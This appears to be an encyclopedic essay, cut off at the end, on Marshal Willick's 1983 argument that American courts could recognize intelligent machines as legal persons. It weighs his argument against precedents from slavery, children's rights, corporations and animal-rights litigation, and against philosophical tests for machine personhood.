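# Marshall S. Willick's 1983 argument that courts could recognize intelligent machines as legal persons

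## The 1983 article and its argument in outline

In *Artificial Intelligence: Some Legal Approaches and Implications*, a twelve-page article in the summer 1983 issue of *AI Magazine*, the American lawyer Marshal S. Willick asked whether US courts might one day recognize an intelligent machine as a legal person, and how far that recognition might go. He expected that they would, and thought judges would compare the machine with human groups and non-human bodies whose status the law had already considered, including slaves, children and corporations. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, a survey of the academic literature, summarizes the article by quoting Willick's prediction that "computers will be acknowledged as persons".

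### Willick and his readers

Willick was twenty-four when the issue came out, based on the birth date in his Lawyers.com directory entry, *Marshal Willick*. He had finished law school at Georgetown in 1982. He joined the Nevada bar that year and the California bar the next, according to the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers profile *Marshal Willick*. Harris calls him a practicing attorney, which may be slightly off for the summer of 1983. He spent two years on the central legal staff of the Nevada Supreme Court before entering private practice, according to the Addicus Books biography *Marshal S. Willick*, so he was probably working for the court when he wrote the article. He later built a career in family law in Las Vegas.

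Willick's first name is spelled "Marshall" on the magazine's contents page but "Marshal" on his later conference paper and in his professional profiles, which causes some trouble in catalogs.

The article appeared in AI Magazine (1983), whose readers were AI researchers. It was printed between an item on that year's national AI conference and a paper on heuristic reasoning about uncertainty. Papers further on cover how to evaluate programs for medical diagnosis and how to build expert systems, which are programs that apply human specialists' knowledge to a narrow field. Few judges or law professors would have looked there. Harris suggests that Willick may have received less scholarly attention because he published outside the law journals, and finds few citations, most from 2018 or later.

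### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own. A natural person is a human being with that status. An artificial person is a non-human legal person created by law, and the standard example is the business corporation. If a corporation signs a lease, it owes the rent, and an unpaid landlord ordinarily sues the corporation rather than its shareholders. This arrangement does not depend on anyone believing that the corporation is conscious.

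A legal person can also have some rights without having others. A corporation can own land, make contracts, sue and be sued. Yampolskiy (2018) points out in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* that corporations in the United States also have rights of free speech and religion. But a corporation cannot vote, marry or adopt a child, and it acts only through people. The Future of Life Institute, comparing corporations with possible AI persons, remarks that with a corporation humans are still "pulling the levers". Human beings can have partial rights too. A ten-year-old can inherit a house but cannot vote, and can usually get out of a contract that would bind an adult.

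The question of whether a machine could be a person breaks up into many smaller questions about particular rights. Willick seems to have seen this, since he asked "how many rights" computers should have. A court could hold that a program owns the money in a bank account and still let its operator switch it off.

Constitutional personhood is one part of the bundle, and it has special weight in American law. It means being a "person" protected by the Constitution, as in the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take life, liberty or property from "any person" without due process of law, or to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. If a legislature passed a statute making some kinds of software artificial persons for the purpose of signing contracts, a later legislature could ordinarily repeal it. But a right that a court finds in the Constitution binds the legislature as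 well.

Reasons for granting legal personhood also differ. Instrumental reasons concern how the grant would be useful to others, for example in settling who pays for an accident or who owns an invention. Inherent reasons concern what the entity is or can do. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a chapter on how legal personality might evolve under pressure from AI, raises much the same question of whether personhood depends on moral worth, sentience or merely the capacity to take a useful part in the legal order.

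When Willick wrote, the law clearly treated machines as property. Eighteen months later, in *The Legal Rights of Robots*, the lawyer Robert Freitas (1985) still described robots as "just inanimate property without rights or duties". He added that computers were not legal persons and had no standing in the judicial system.

### The argument step by step

Reconstructed from the article's abstract and the passages that Harris quotes, the argument runs as follows.

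1. American law has granted the status of person to some groups and denied it to others. *(Description of law.)*
2. Machines are growing more like human beings. Willick wrote of the "increasing similarity between humans and machines" and of "continuing order-of-magnitude leaps in computer development". *(Forecast: the leaps up to 1983 were a matter of record, their continuation was not.)*
3. Faced with a dispute over a machine's status, courts will reason by analogy from existing cases. *(Forecast, with a description of ordinary judicial method behind it.)*
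4. When a machine's duplication of human abilities "is perfect, distinctions may constitute mere prejudice". *(Moral claim.)*
5. Therefore "computers will be acknowledged as persons", perhaps soon. *(Forecast.)*

The conclusion is a prediction about judges, and either it or the moral claim could be true without the other. Courts have upheld many distinctions that later generations called prejudice. They might also recognize a machine for administrative reasons, without considering its merits. Willick linked the two by arguing that giving computers rights would help to keep justice in "a society of equals under the law". This argument assumes that computers are among the equals, which is the point in dispute.

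The argument depends mainly on its analogies. A court that reasons by analogy takes a decided case, picks out the feature that justified the result, and asks whether the new case shares it. Judges often leave that feature unstated or describe it in several ways, so opposing lawyers can use the same precedent. For example, a computer's advocate could argue that the law made the corporation a person because that was convenient, even though a corporation neither breathes nor feels. An opponent could reply that legislatures authorized corporations for the benefit of the human beings behind them, and that a computer has no such human beings behind it.

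Neither side's argument about corporations depends on the growing likeness between humans and machines, since states do not charter companies for resembling people. Likeness matters when machines are compared with human beings whom the law once excluded. There the skeptic has a different reply, that those people were always human and the law was wrong about them. Willick's premise about technical progress therefore supports some of his analogies but is irrelevant to others.

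There was also a large gap in 1983 between "increasing" similarity and a duplication that "is perfect". The technology writer Steven K. Roberts, who regularly attended AI conferences, surveyed the field that December. Roberts (1983), in *New applications raise social and legal issues*, spent several paragraphs on why a program would struggle with a request for "data on 370 sites", which could mean 370 locations or locations that used a certain type of computer. A human assistant would know at once which was meant. The impressive systems were narrow, such as MYCIN, a Stanford program that Roberts (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credited with outperforming human diagnosticians on infectious blood diseases. A reader of *AI Magazine* could accept that machines already beat specialists at particular tasks and still think that a machine with ordinary common sense was a long way off. Willick's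 argument required the trend to continue and to extend beyond narrow tasks.

Willick cited Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), for the idea that people would come to recognize intelligent machines as persons. Harris checked the passage in a later edition and found that McCorduck discussed intelligence and the capacity to think, but not legal personhood specifically. This is more serious than the usual citation error because a machine could pass any test of thinking and still be property, and Willick's whole task was to show how a thinking machine could become a legal person.

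A more practical difficulty is how the question would reach a judge. Courts decide the disputes that parties bring them, and a computer without standing cannot be a party. The legal scholar Christopher Stone had faced the same problem in his 1972 article "Should Trees Have Standing?", which proposed legal rights for the natural environment. Harris reports that by 1987 Stone was suggesting that a guardian might speak for an AI, even one that had feelings or interests only in a metaphorical sense. Perhaps the machine's status is more likely to come up in a dispute between two human parties, such as an owner and an injured customer. The court could then settle the dispute on the narrowest available ground, without ruling on the status of machines in general.

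Roberts described a route to rights that did not, at least at first, go through the courts. In December 1983 he wrote that as companies came to run on AI, the legal line between company and computer could blur until a computer indirectly held the rights of a corporation. After that, he thought, it would be hard to argue against full membership in society. Two months later he listed women, minorities, fetuses and corporations as earlier admissions to that society, and ended with machines that can sue and be sued. Neither piece mentions Willick. The comparison between machines and these earlier groups was evidently circulating among people who followed AI, and Willick's version stands out mainly for its serious attention to how the law works.

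Willick also expected politics to play a part. He thought a movement for "emancipation for artificially intelligent computers" could arise and succeed quickly, given the pace of computer development. This forecast about public opinion does not follow from precedent. It does not follow from the pace of development either, since hardware can improve greatly without changing voters' views of it.

In the abstract, Willick also considers the legal status of the "human/machine interface", his phrase for arrangements that join a human being and a machine. Here the argument starts with someone who is already a natural person, such as a patient with an artificial heart, who plainly remains one. If no particular amount of added machinery would end that status, then being made of machinery cannot disqualify a thing from personhood. An opponent can still answer that the patient was born human and the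 computer was not, but must then explain why origin should decide the question.

### From robots that do harm to computers with rights

Philosophers touched on the subject well before any lawyer did. In 1964, Hilary Putnam wrote that "the civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much faster than anyone then expected. The first paper Harris finds that discusses legal status in some depth is by the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig, who published it in December 1981 after presenting an earlier version at a symposium in 1979.

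Lehman-Wilzig (1981), in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, published in *Futures*, set out four categories of harmful behavior by AI. He illustrated them from cybernetic research and science fiction, with particular attention to crimes by "humanoid" machines. He then went through legal categories that might cover such harm: product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, children, and adults of "diminished capacity". These ranged from treating the robot as property to treating it as a fully responsible entity. The choice of category can change who is responsible for an injury. Responsibility typically falls on the manufacturer under product liability and on the keeper under the rules for dangerous animals, while a robot treated as fully responsible would answer for the injury itself.

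This scale deals with responsibility and has little to do with protecting the machine. Harris finds no explicit moral concern for artificial entities in the 1981 paper, though one footnote raises the question of whether shooting a humanoid would be murder. Willick covered some of the same precedents, including slavery and childhood, but asked which rights machines might be entitled to, and how many. He seems to have done so independently. Harris, who traced the paper's early citations, dates its first explicit use in work on legal futures for AI to 1987.

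Willick also added a decision-maker, the court. Lehman-Wilzig supposed that the robot might gain legal status gradually, as the slave had acquired a "more 'human' legal character", and he openly called the exercise "jurisprudential speculation". Willick asked how a court would rule on the question under existing precedents. This makes the forecast definite, because a court either has or has not made such a ruling. But it leaves out legislatures, which can create an artificial person by statute without any analogy to existing persons, and can refuse to create one however good the analogy is.

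Willick returned to the subject once, in *Constitutional Law and Artificial Intelligence* (Willick, 1985), presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The paper offered little that was new, since Harris notes that it was "largely abstracted from" the 1983 article and cited nothing else. Its title is more pointed, however, because it puts constitutional law first and so emphasizes the most demanding kind of recognition, which a legislature could not simply take back. At the same conference, Wilks (1985) addressed duties in *Responsible Computers?*, arguing that computers could already be said to have human attributes and discussing how blame and punishment might apply to them. A legal person has duties as well as rights, but the passages of Willick's article that Harris quotes deal almost entirely with rights.

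## Excluded human beings and corporations as precedents

Harris lists six precedents from Willick's 1983 article: slaves, the dead, fetuses, children, corporations and people with intellectual disabilities. Slavery is the closest to the position of machines, because American law once allowed people to own slaves as they now own machines. It is also the hardest precedent to reconcile with Willick's expectation that courts would be the ones to recognize machines as legal persons.

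### Slavery

American law was inconsistent about whether a slave was a person. The Constitution used the phrase "other Persons" instead of "slaves" and counted three-fifths of them toward a state's seats in the House of Representatives. State law let owners sell, mortgage and bequeath slaves as property.

The contradiction was sharpest in criminal law. *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?*, a book chapter, points out that American law denied slaves many of the rights of persons but held them responsible for their crimes. In 1855 Missouri tried an enslaved woman named Celia for killing her owner, who had repeatedly raped her. A state statute made it a crime to force sex on "any woman", and her lawyers asked the judge to tell the jury that this included Celia. He refused, the jury convicted her, and the state hanged her. Four years later a lawyer in Virginia argued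 that an enslaved woman named Amy could not be guilty of stealing from the mail, because the postal statute applied only to a "person". U.S. Chief Justice Roger Taney, who heard the case on circuit, ruled that a slave was both property and a person, and as a person had to obey the law.

Slaves were held responsible for crimes for generations without coming any closer to freedom, so a court that held a robot responsible for a crime might not help the robot.

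Taney wrote the majority opinion in the Dred Scott case of 1857. Scott, a slave from Missouri, had lived with his owner, an army doctor, in Illinois and the Wisconsin Territory, where slavery was illegal. Missouri allowed people held as slaves to sue for their freedom, so Scott did not face the problem of standing that a computer would. Precedent also favored him. Since 1824 the Missouri courts had been freeing slaves whose owners had taken them to live where slavery was illegal, and in 1850 a St. Louis jury freed Scott. Two years later the Missouri Supreme Court reversed the verdict and abandoned its earlier decisions, saying that times had changed.

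Scott then tried the federal courts, which could hear his claim only if he and his opponent were citizens of different states. Taney held that Black Americans descended from slaves, free or enslaved, could not be citizens of the United States. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the decision left freed slaves persons under the Constitution but not citizens, although many had been voting in free states for years. Taney also held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, partly because a ban would take an owner's property without due process of law. He relied on a clause that protects any "person", and treated the slaveholder as the person it protected.

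Undoing this took a civil war and two constitutional amendments. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. The Fourteenth, in 1868, made nearly everyone born in the country a citizen, which overrode Taney's ruling. The Supreme Court still upheld racial segregation in 1896 and did not reject it in public schools until 1954.

This history fits poorly with Willick's forecast that the growing likeness between machines and humans will move the courts. Slaves were equally human throughout, but the law changed with politics, moving against them between 1824 and 1852, when Missouri's judges changed their minds, and in their favor between 1857 and 1868. *From Slaves to Synths?* calls personhood "a political achievement" for much this reason. On this evidence, a machine that matched human beings in every ability would still need allies with votes. Willick's prediction of an emancipation movement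 fits the record better than his prediction about judges.

Courts did sometimes act before legislatures, though. In 1783 William Cushing, the chief justice of Massachusetts, told a jury that slavery was incompatible with the state's new constitution, which declared all men "born free and equal". Slavery there soon disappeared without a statute. A Canadian case is even closer to Willick's forecast. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, women in much of Canada were once persons for the purpose of voting but not for holding some public offices. In 1929 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, ruled that the "persons" who could sit in the Senate included women. The judges had a broad word to interpret, and Canadian women had already been voting in federal elections for about a decade. An American judge deciding whether "any person" in the Fourteenth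 Amendment includes intelligent machines would also have a broad word to interpret, but the public might not have mostly accepted the change already.

### Children, disability, fetuses and the dead

The history of children's rights supports Willick's argument better, because judges led part of the change. In 1964 an Arizona juvenile court sent fifteen-year-old Gerald Gault to a state institution for up to six years over an obscene phone call. An adult would have faced at most two months in jail. Gault had no lawyer and no chance to question the neighbor who complained. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that children facing confinement had a right to both, and two years later it described school students as "persons" under the Constitution. Other changes came through a 1938 federal statute that restricted child labor and a 1971 constitutional amendment that lowered the voting age to eighteen.

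A lawyer following Willick's method could conclude from this that courts may recognize rights one at a time, and that a parent or guardian can exercise them for a holder who cannot. But nobody in Gault's case disputed that the boy was a person, and the justices were deciding what the state owed him. A court would first have to rule that a machine is something to which the state can owe duties.

The law came to protect people with intellectual disabilities more over the twentieth century. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's plan to sterilize Carrie Buck, whom the state had labeled feeble-minded. Congress guaranteed disabled children a public education in 1975. In 1982, the year before Willick's article, the Court held that Nicholas Romeo, who lived in a Pennsylvania institution, had a constitutional right to reasonably safe conditions and freedom from unreasonable restraint. Romeo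 was thirty-three and, by the Court's description, had the mental capacity of an eighteen-month-old.

Romeo's case shows that someone can have constitutional rights without the intelligence to understand them, which removes one reason for excluding a machine of limited intelligence. But because Romeo's rights did not depend on his intelligence, a computer's advocate cannot cite his case to show that intelligence is a basis for rights. The obvious other grounds are that he was human and that he could suffer, and a computer may meet neither condition, however well it reasons.

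Fetuses have had the least settled status of the six. Courts had long let a child inherit from a father who died before the birth, and from 1946 American courts began to let children sue for injuries suffered in the womb. Both rules generally required the child to be born alive. In Roe v. Wade (1973), the Supreme Court held that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment does not include the unborn. Justice Harry Blackmun reviewed the Constitution's uses of the word and found that nearly all applied only after birth. Few of those uses would fit a corporation either, yet corporations already counted as persons under the same amendment. The ruling is also discouraging for machines, because even a strong prospect of developing every human ability did not make a fetus a constitutional person.

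The U.S. Supreme Court overruled Roe in 2022 without deciding whether a fetus is a constitutional person. In February 2024, Alabama's supreme court interpreted a statute on the wrongful death of children to cover frozen embryos. The court extended a legal status by interpretation, roughly as Willick imagined for computers, but within three weeks lawmakers removed much of the ruling's practical effect by shielding fertility clinics from liability.

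The law gives some force to the wishes of the dead, although they seem an odd choice of precedent because death ends legal personality. An executor carries out the will and can sue on behalf of the estate. In the nineteenth century, American legislatures also began to replace the old rule that a claim for injury died with the victim. So the law can serve a person's interests even when that person cannot know about it.

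The legal definition of death was also topical in 1983. Machines could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after the brain had died, and states were adopting a model law that counted the irreversible loss of all brain function as death. Under that law, a permanently unconscious patient whose brain stem still works is alive, and the patient remains a person despite not thinking. A computer's advocate would therefore go too far in arguing from the model law that legal personhood depends on a working brain, or on anything that does the same job.

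### Corporations

Legislatures made corporations legal persons, and courts then gave them constitutional rights. In the early republic, a state usually chartered each company by a separate act. Weaver (2014), writing in *Slate*, notes that the first American corporations were banks, insurers, water companies and transportation companies. People regarded these as essential public services, and the companies needed some of the rights of real people to provide them. A company that could own land and sue in its own name could build a bridge and collect tolls for decades, even as shareholders died or sold their shares. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, writes that granting personality became a formality in the twentieth century.

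The Supreme Court protected corporations as early as 1819, when it stopped New Hampshire from taking over Dartmouth College by rewriting its charter. In his opinion, Chief Justice John Marshall called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", which existed only because the law recognized it. In 1844 the Court held that a railroad company could count as a citizen of the state that chartered it, for the purpose of suing and being sued in federal court. Taney denied Dred Scott the same status thirteen years later.

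In 1886, before hearing a tax dispute between Santa Clara County and the Southern Pacific Railroad, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices did not want argument on whether the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause covered corporations, because they all thought it did. The written opinion decided the case on other grounds, but the court reporter's summary included Waite's remark, and later judges treated the point as settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on certain corporate spending to influence ballot measures, on free speech grounds. Corporations still lack some protections, and Chesterman gives the right against self-incrimination as an example.

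The Southern Pacific case is the most encouraging precedent for Willick. With hardly any argument, judges treated a railroad company as a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment, eighteen years after the states had ratified it with freed slaves in mind. They did not have to decide whether the company could think. A court therefore could not reject a computer's claim to personhood merely because the computer is neither human nor conscious. But legislatures had already made the railroad a legal person before the judges considered it, which no legislature had done for computers.

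### Inherent and instrumental reasons

Freed slaves and corporations became persons for different reasons. Chesterman distinguishes inherent from instrumental reasons for legal personality and complains that writers on AI shift between the two. They typically start from the corporation, which is a person because that is convenient, but their examples assume a machine that is becoming indistinguishable from a human being. That resemblance would hardly matter if the reason were convenience. Willick is open to the same complaint because he listed corporations alongside slaves and children.

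Instrumental and inherent reasons for legal personhood would give a machine different things. Suppose a delivery robot runs someone over. An instrumental case for personhood would give the robot a bank account, insurance and the capacity to be sued, and a legislature could end the arrangement if it worked badly. It would not stop the owner from scrapping the robot. An inherent case would first challenge the owner's power to sell or destroy the robot, and would hold even if respecting the robot's personhood were expensive. Willick's hope for "a society of equals under the law" needs an inherent reason, which the corporate precedent cannot supply. The history of slavery could, but only if someone first showed that the machine has whatever characteristic of human beings made it wrong to enslave them.

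Some theorists hold what Chesterman calls the realist theory, that a corporation exists as a real entity before the law recognizes it. In the theory's extreme form, the corporation is also a moral person. If the realist theory were right, corporations would be a precedent for basing legal personality on something inherent in the entity. Judges and legislators have mostly preferred the view that a corporation has personality because the state chose to grant it. Chesterman's conclusion is close to that of the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that "person" "signifies what law makes it signify".

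Slavery can also supply an instrumental reason, though not an attractive one. A Roman master could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and people who dealt with the slave could generally claim against the master up to the value of the fund. Chesterman reports that some writers on AI have seen an analogy here, including Ugo Pagallo, who calls the arrangement a sort of "proto-limited liability company". The arrangement was useful to the master and his trading partners, but it did not free the slave. Anyone who cites the law of slavery in support of machine rights therefore has to specify which part of it they mean.

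### Objections to the comparison

The main objection to the precedent of slavery is that slaves were human all along. Chesterman's later chapter, *From Slaves to Synths?*, adds the moral objection that equating AI with oppressed people risks trivializing the achievement of human rights. On this view, the law came to include excluded people because others could imagine their suffering, whereas machines only simulate a response.

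The best reply starts from Dred Scott, where Taney knew that Scott was human and ruled against him anyway, so being human did not secure equal status in 1857. Saying that it does now states the present rule without justifying it. New York's courts ran into this difficulty after 2013, when the Nonhuman Rights Project sued on behalf of four captive chimpanzees. An appellate court refused them habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Infants and people in comas cannot bear such duties either, but in a parallel case the court answered that they are still human beings, which Chesterman calls circular.

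But that circularity does little to help a machine's case, because judges who refused to recognize a chimpanzee, which can plainly suffer, are unlikely to recognize a computer first. Chesterman thinks the chimpanzees' failure is a bad sign for AI, and that forecast seems right. *From Slaves to Synths?* concedes that if machines ever showed consciousness and emotion, refusing to recognize them might resemble past exclusions, but it holds that no system has yet offered such evidence.

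There is a different objection to the corporate precedent. Chesterman points out that a corporation consists of human beings and acts through them, whereas human beings merely make an AI system. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the absence of humans in control might justify tighter limits on AI persons than on corporations, but that AI systems also seem more like humans than corporations do, which might justify more rights.

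Ships make a better reply than corporations here, because a ship is a machine and has no members as a company does. Harris, citing Joshua Gellers, notes that US law has given ships a kind of legal personhood since at least the nineteenth century, although lawyers dispute what some of the cases mean. In admiralty law, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and the court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. This is useful when the ship is in port but its owner is overseas. However, a ship's personhood consists almost entirely of liability, and human beings still have to defend it in court.

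The most practical objection is that machine persons could protect the people behind them from liability. Chesterman warns that owners and makers would have an incentive to shift risk onto the machine, a criticism that also applies to the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion of "electronic persons". *From Slaves to Synths?* gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to seek compensation from the car, which owns nothing.

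Critics of machine personhood can point to the case of the International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up with its own legal personality. The council ran up large debts trying to support the price of tin and collapsed in 1985. Its creditors sued the member governments, and in 1989 Britain's highest court held that the governments did not have to pay.

Defenders can answer that this danger already exists in company law. Limited liability protects shareholders to encourage investment, and courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" to hold the people behind a company liable when the corporate form has been abused. A legislature could also refuse to register a machine without enough insurance. Chesterman accepts that courts could develop a version of veil-piercing for AI, but adds that if a person can manipulate a machine to escape liability, the machine probably should not have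 had a separate legal personality. Requiring insurance also gives little support to the case for personhood, because insurance works just as well when the machine is property.

The liability objection is much weaker against an inherent claim. A legislature could forbid owners from destroying a conscious machine and still make them pay for the harm it does, much as states punish cruelty to dogs and hold the dogs' keepers liable for bites.

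## How a court might decide that a machine is a person

Willick proposed that a judge who took a machine's inherent claim seriously could decide which machines qualify by their likeness to human beings. Once a machine's "duplication" of human abilities "is perfect", he wrote, "distinctions may constitute mere prejudice".

A machine could match people in its behavior, its abilities or its inner experience. Suppose a household robot pleads with its owner not to switch it off, as a frightened person would. The pleading is behavior, while explaining what it would miss and proposing a compromise takes ability. A transcript of the conversation could not establish whether the robot feels afraid, because fear is an inner experience.

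### Behavior, ability and experience

Behavior is the easiest of these to prove in court. Solum's law review essay *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) describes the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human, and each tries to pass as the human. The machine succeeds if it fools questioners about half the time. Turing designed the test so that nobody would have to define thinking first. A lawyer could stage it in front of a jury.

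But it is odd to reward a machine for passing as human. Turing noticed that a machine would give itself away by doing arithmetic too quickly and accurately, so it would have to make mistakes on purpose. Read literally, Willick's standard of perfect duplication would also favor a machine that hid its abilities over an otherwise identical machine that used them.

A test of ability avoids this problem, but the court would have to say which abilities count. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. IBM then retired the machine, and nobody thought the company had wronged it. One extraordinary ability is not enough, so Willick would need to require something close to the full range of human abilities. Many people lack that range, including Nicholas Romeo, who still had constitutional rights. A court could therefore treat ability as one way to qualify for personhood, but hardly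 as the only way.

The best-known argument that behavior is not enough is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. People outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man is only matching shapes. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are. Another philosopher, Steve Torrance, made a similar point about pain in 1984. According to Harris, Torrance held that a machine that only imitated pain, however realistically, would not deserve the concern owed to one in real agony.

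Michael Scriven had proposed a more direct test in 1960, which Harris also describes. Engineers would teach a robot English, teach it not to lie, and then ask it whether it has feelings or is a person. The first robot to answer yes would qualify. A court using this test would have to trust that the engineers had succeeded in teaching the robot not to lie. If the robot had learned English from human writing, its answer might only reflect what people write about their own feelings.

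Whether Willick's remark about prejudice is right depends on whether the machine duplicates human experience or only human behavior. If it duplicates experience, refusing to protect it because it is made of metal does look like prejudice. *The Legal Rights of Robots* quotes Hilary Putnam making this point by comparing discrimination based on the hardness of an organism's body parts to discrimination based on skin color. But courts have no agreed way to confirm that a machine has experiences. A court can confirm that a machine behaves like a human, but if the likeness ends there, an opponent can reasonably argue for treating it differently because it may not experience anything and so may not be capable of being wronged.

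*Tool or Colleague?*, a critique of the case for AI personhood, cites a passage where Solum compares rejecting such personhood to slave owners' reasons for denying slaves constitutional rights. That comparison also depends on the machine having experiences, because slaves felt it when they were whipped, and their owners knew this.

Willick's defenders could answer that nobody can inspect another human being's experience either. People infer it from what others say and do, so demanding more from a machine would be a double standard. The answer has some force, but inferences about other people also rest on shared biology. Someone who cries out when burned has much the same nerves as the person watching. A computer lacks that resemblance, and if its makers trained it to imitate human speech, it might plead for its life whether or not it felt anything. So its behavior is still evidence of experience,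 but weaker evidence than a person's behavior would be.

The passage that Willick cited from Pamela McCorduck does not help here, because it is about intelligence. Elsewhere in the book, as Harris notes, McCorduck writes that accepting the idea of an intelligent machine would leave people with "a moral dilemma in pulling that plug". That passage would have supported Willick better, although it does not predict what a court would do about the dilemma.

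### Hubbard's three capacities

In 2011 the law professor F. Patrick Hubbard proposed a test that does not require a machine to resemble human beings. Under it, an artificial entity should have a legal right to personhood if it has three capacities:

1. It can interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication.
2. It has a sense of being a self, and cares about achieving its own plan for its life.
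3. It can live in a community with other persons on the basis of, at least, mutual self-interest.

A machine could pass Hubbard's test even if its mind were very unlike a human's, but it would fail if it convincingly imitated a human being and wanted nothing for itself. Hubbard treats the capacities as sufficient for personhood, which does not imply that everyone who lacks them should lose it. A newborn baby, for example, has no plan for its life but is still a person on other grounds.

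The second capacity raises the problem of experience again, because a court would have to distinguish a machine that has a sense of self from one that only talks as if it did. A judge could still look for evidence, such as whether the machine pursues the same aims over months, gives up small benefits to achieve them, and objects when someone interferes with them.

A manufacturer could respond by building machines with no aims of their own. Such a machine might be as clever as any human and still have no claim to personhood under Hubbard's test, while Willick's standard would leave its status unclear. Hubbard's result seems more sensible if the machine truly wants nothing, but it is harder to accept if the manufacturer has only trained the machine not to mention its wishes.

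### Replacing a person part by part

Willick's alternative analysis starts from the human/machine interface, and his abstract notes the difficulty of setting an absolute point beyond which legal recognition will not extend. Such interfaces were in the news after surgeons at the University of Utah gave a retired dentist, Barney Clark, a permanent artificial heart in December 1982. He lived for 112 days while a large air compressor beside his bed drove the heart.

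Suppose that a woman, Ruth, has an artificial heart and two artificial legs. She then develops a brain disease. Over ten years, doctors replace each failing region of her brain with a device that does the same job, until no living brain tissue remains. Her memories and habits stay the same, and her husband notices no change. If she owned a house at the start, it is hard to name the operation that ended her ownership.

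A nephew who stands to inherit the house might ask a court to declare Ruth dead, arguing that her brain has irreversibly stopped working. Ruth would attend the hearing and object. Most judges would surely rule in her favor, and to do so they would have to accept that a device can carry on the functions that matter.

The next step is to imagine a factory-built machine with the same parts in the same arrangement, but no human past. If Ruth is a person, it seems arbitrary to call her mechanical twin property. William Lycan argued along these lines in a 1985 paper mainly about abortion. According to Harris, Lycan thought people could in principle build artificial humans whose claim to personhood was no weaker than anyone else's.

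The absence of a clear cut-off does not by itself establish this conclusion. Some men are bald and others are not, even though no single hair makes the difference. Lawmakers often draw partly arbitrary lines through gradual changes. Americans can vote at eighteen but not the day before, though nobody matures overnight. A legislature could likewise require a minimum amount of living human brain tissue for an entity to count as a natural person. That line would be crude, and it would be cruel to Ruth, but it would not be incoherent just because it was vague.

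History often matters in law, but the argument for the factory-built twin depends instead on the claim that it is irrelevant. Two babies may be alike in every respect, yet the one born in El Paso is an American citizen and the one born across the river may not be. Ruth was also a person long before her first operation, so a court would need a reason to take that status away, whereas it would have to grant the twin a status it has never had. A judge could rule for Ruth on this ground without deciding whether her twin is a person.

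Something's history is a much poorer guide to whether it can suffer. If Ruth still feels pain when her devices register an injury, it would be strange for an identical set of devices to feel nothing because it came from a factory. Someone who denies that machines can be conscious will say that Ruth's experience faded as the operations went on, even though she kept insisting that it had not. One contributor to a 1960 philosophy volume that Harris discusses took roughly this view. He thought a machine made of protein might be conscious but one made of vacuum tubes and transistors could not be, and he offered no proof beyond "well-disciplined common sense". Ruth's case makes this view harder to defend, because anyone who holds it would have to tell her that she feels nothing while she argues that she does.

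The replacement example gives good support to the narrow claim that artificial materials should not disqualify a thing from personhood. It helps the twin's case because the twin copies the organization of a human brain. The example does not extend to a computer that produces humanlike conversation by some quite different process, and that computer's advocate would have to show separately that the difference in design does not matter.

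### How many rights

A court that recognized a computer as a person would still have to decide "how many rights" it should have. Built In's *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?*, an extract from a book on AI and personhood, likewise separates whether a being has any legal status from what rights that status brings. Judges do not always separate the two. In a 2015 New York chimpanzee case, Justice Barbara Jaffe wrote that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" way, with no position between a person and a thing. That may be true of the initial classification, but not of the rights that follow, since children and corporations are legal persons without all the rights of an adult human.

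Willick's abstract allows for limits on recognition, and others at the time also looked for a middle position. The information scientist Chris Fields, who cited Willick's 1985 paper, argued in 1987 that highly intelligent computer systems were more than "mere" tools even if they were less than citizens.

Solum's two thought experiments show why the answer should depend on the right at issue. In one, someone tries to appoint an AI as a trustee, who holds and manages property for another person's benefit. A grandmother might leave $200,000 for her grandson's education and name a program as trustee. The program would have to invest the money and decide whether a year at cooking school counts as education. It would also need funds or insurance to repay the grandson if it breached its duties and lost the money. None of this requires a court to decide whether the program has feelings. Solum wanted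 the legal setting to bring out the "cash value" of philosophical claims about AI, and suspected that only some make a practical difference.

In Solum's other scenario, an AI invokes the individual rights in the Constitution. Harris notes that Solum was asking about rights "for the AI's own sake", so it is much harder to avoid the question of whether the AI has experiences. A program that feels and wants nothing can be an excellent trustee, but it is unclear what it would lose by being locked up. The same machine could therefore qualify as a trustee but have no good claim to constitutional rights. Willick's single standard of likeness does not separate the two cases. Solum also warned against moving too easily from a legal conclusion to a moral one. Willick's argument needs the same caution in moving from a moral conclusion to a legal one, because a court may lack the power to correct every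 prejudice it notices.

Even perfect duplication of a human mind would not justify giving a machine the same rights as a human. If a program could vote, its operator could make a million copies before election day. A backup would also change what it means to switch a program off, since someone could restart it a year later with its memories intact. These real differences would justify a legislature in treating machines differently. Willick's "society of equals under the law" would need special rules for members that anyone with enough hardware could copy.

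### What American courts have asked

In 2021, the law professor Nadia Banteka examined the reasons American judges had given for treating artificial entities as legal persons. She searched case law from 1809 onward for terms such as "legal person" and "juridical person", concentrating on the years before a 1947 federal statute defined "person" to include corporations and similar bodies. She narrowed the results to fifty-three state and federal cases. She then gave each condition that the judges relied on a label, thirty-two in all, and counted how often the conditions appeared.

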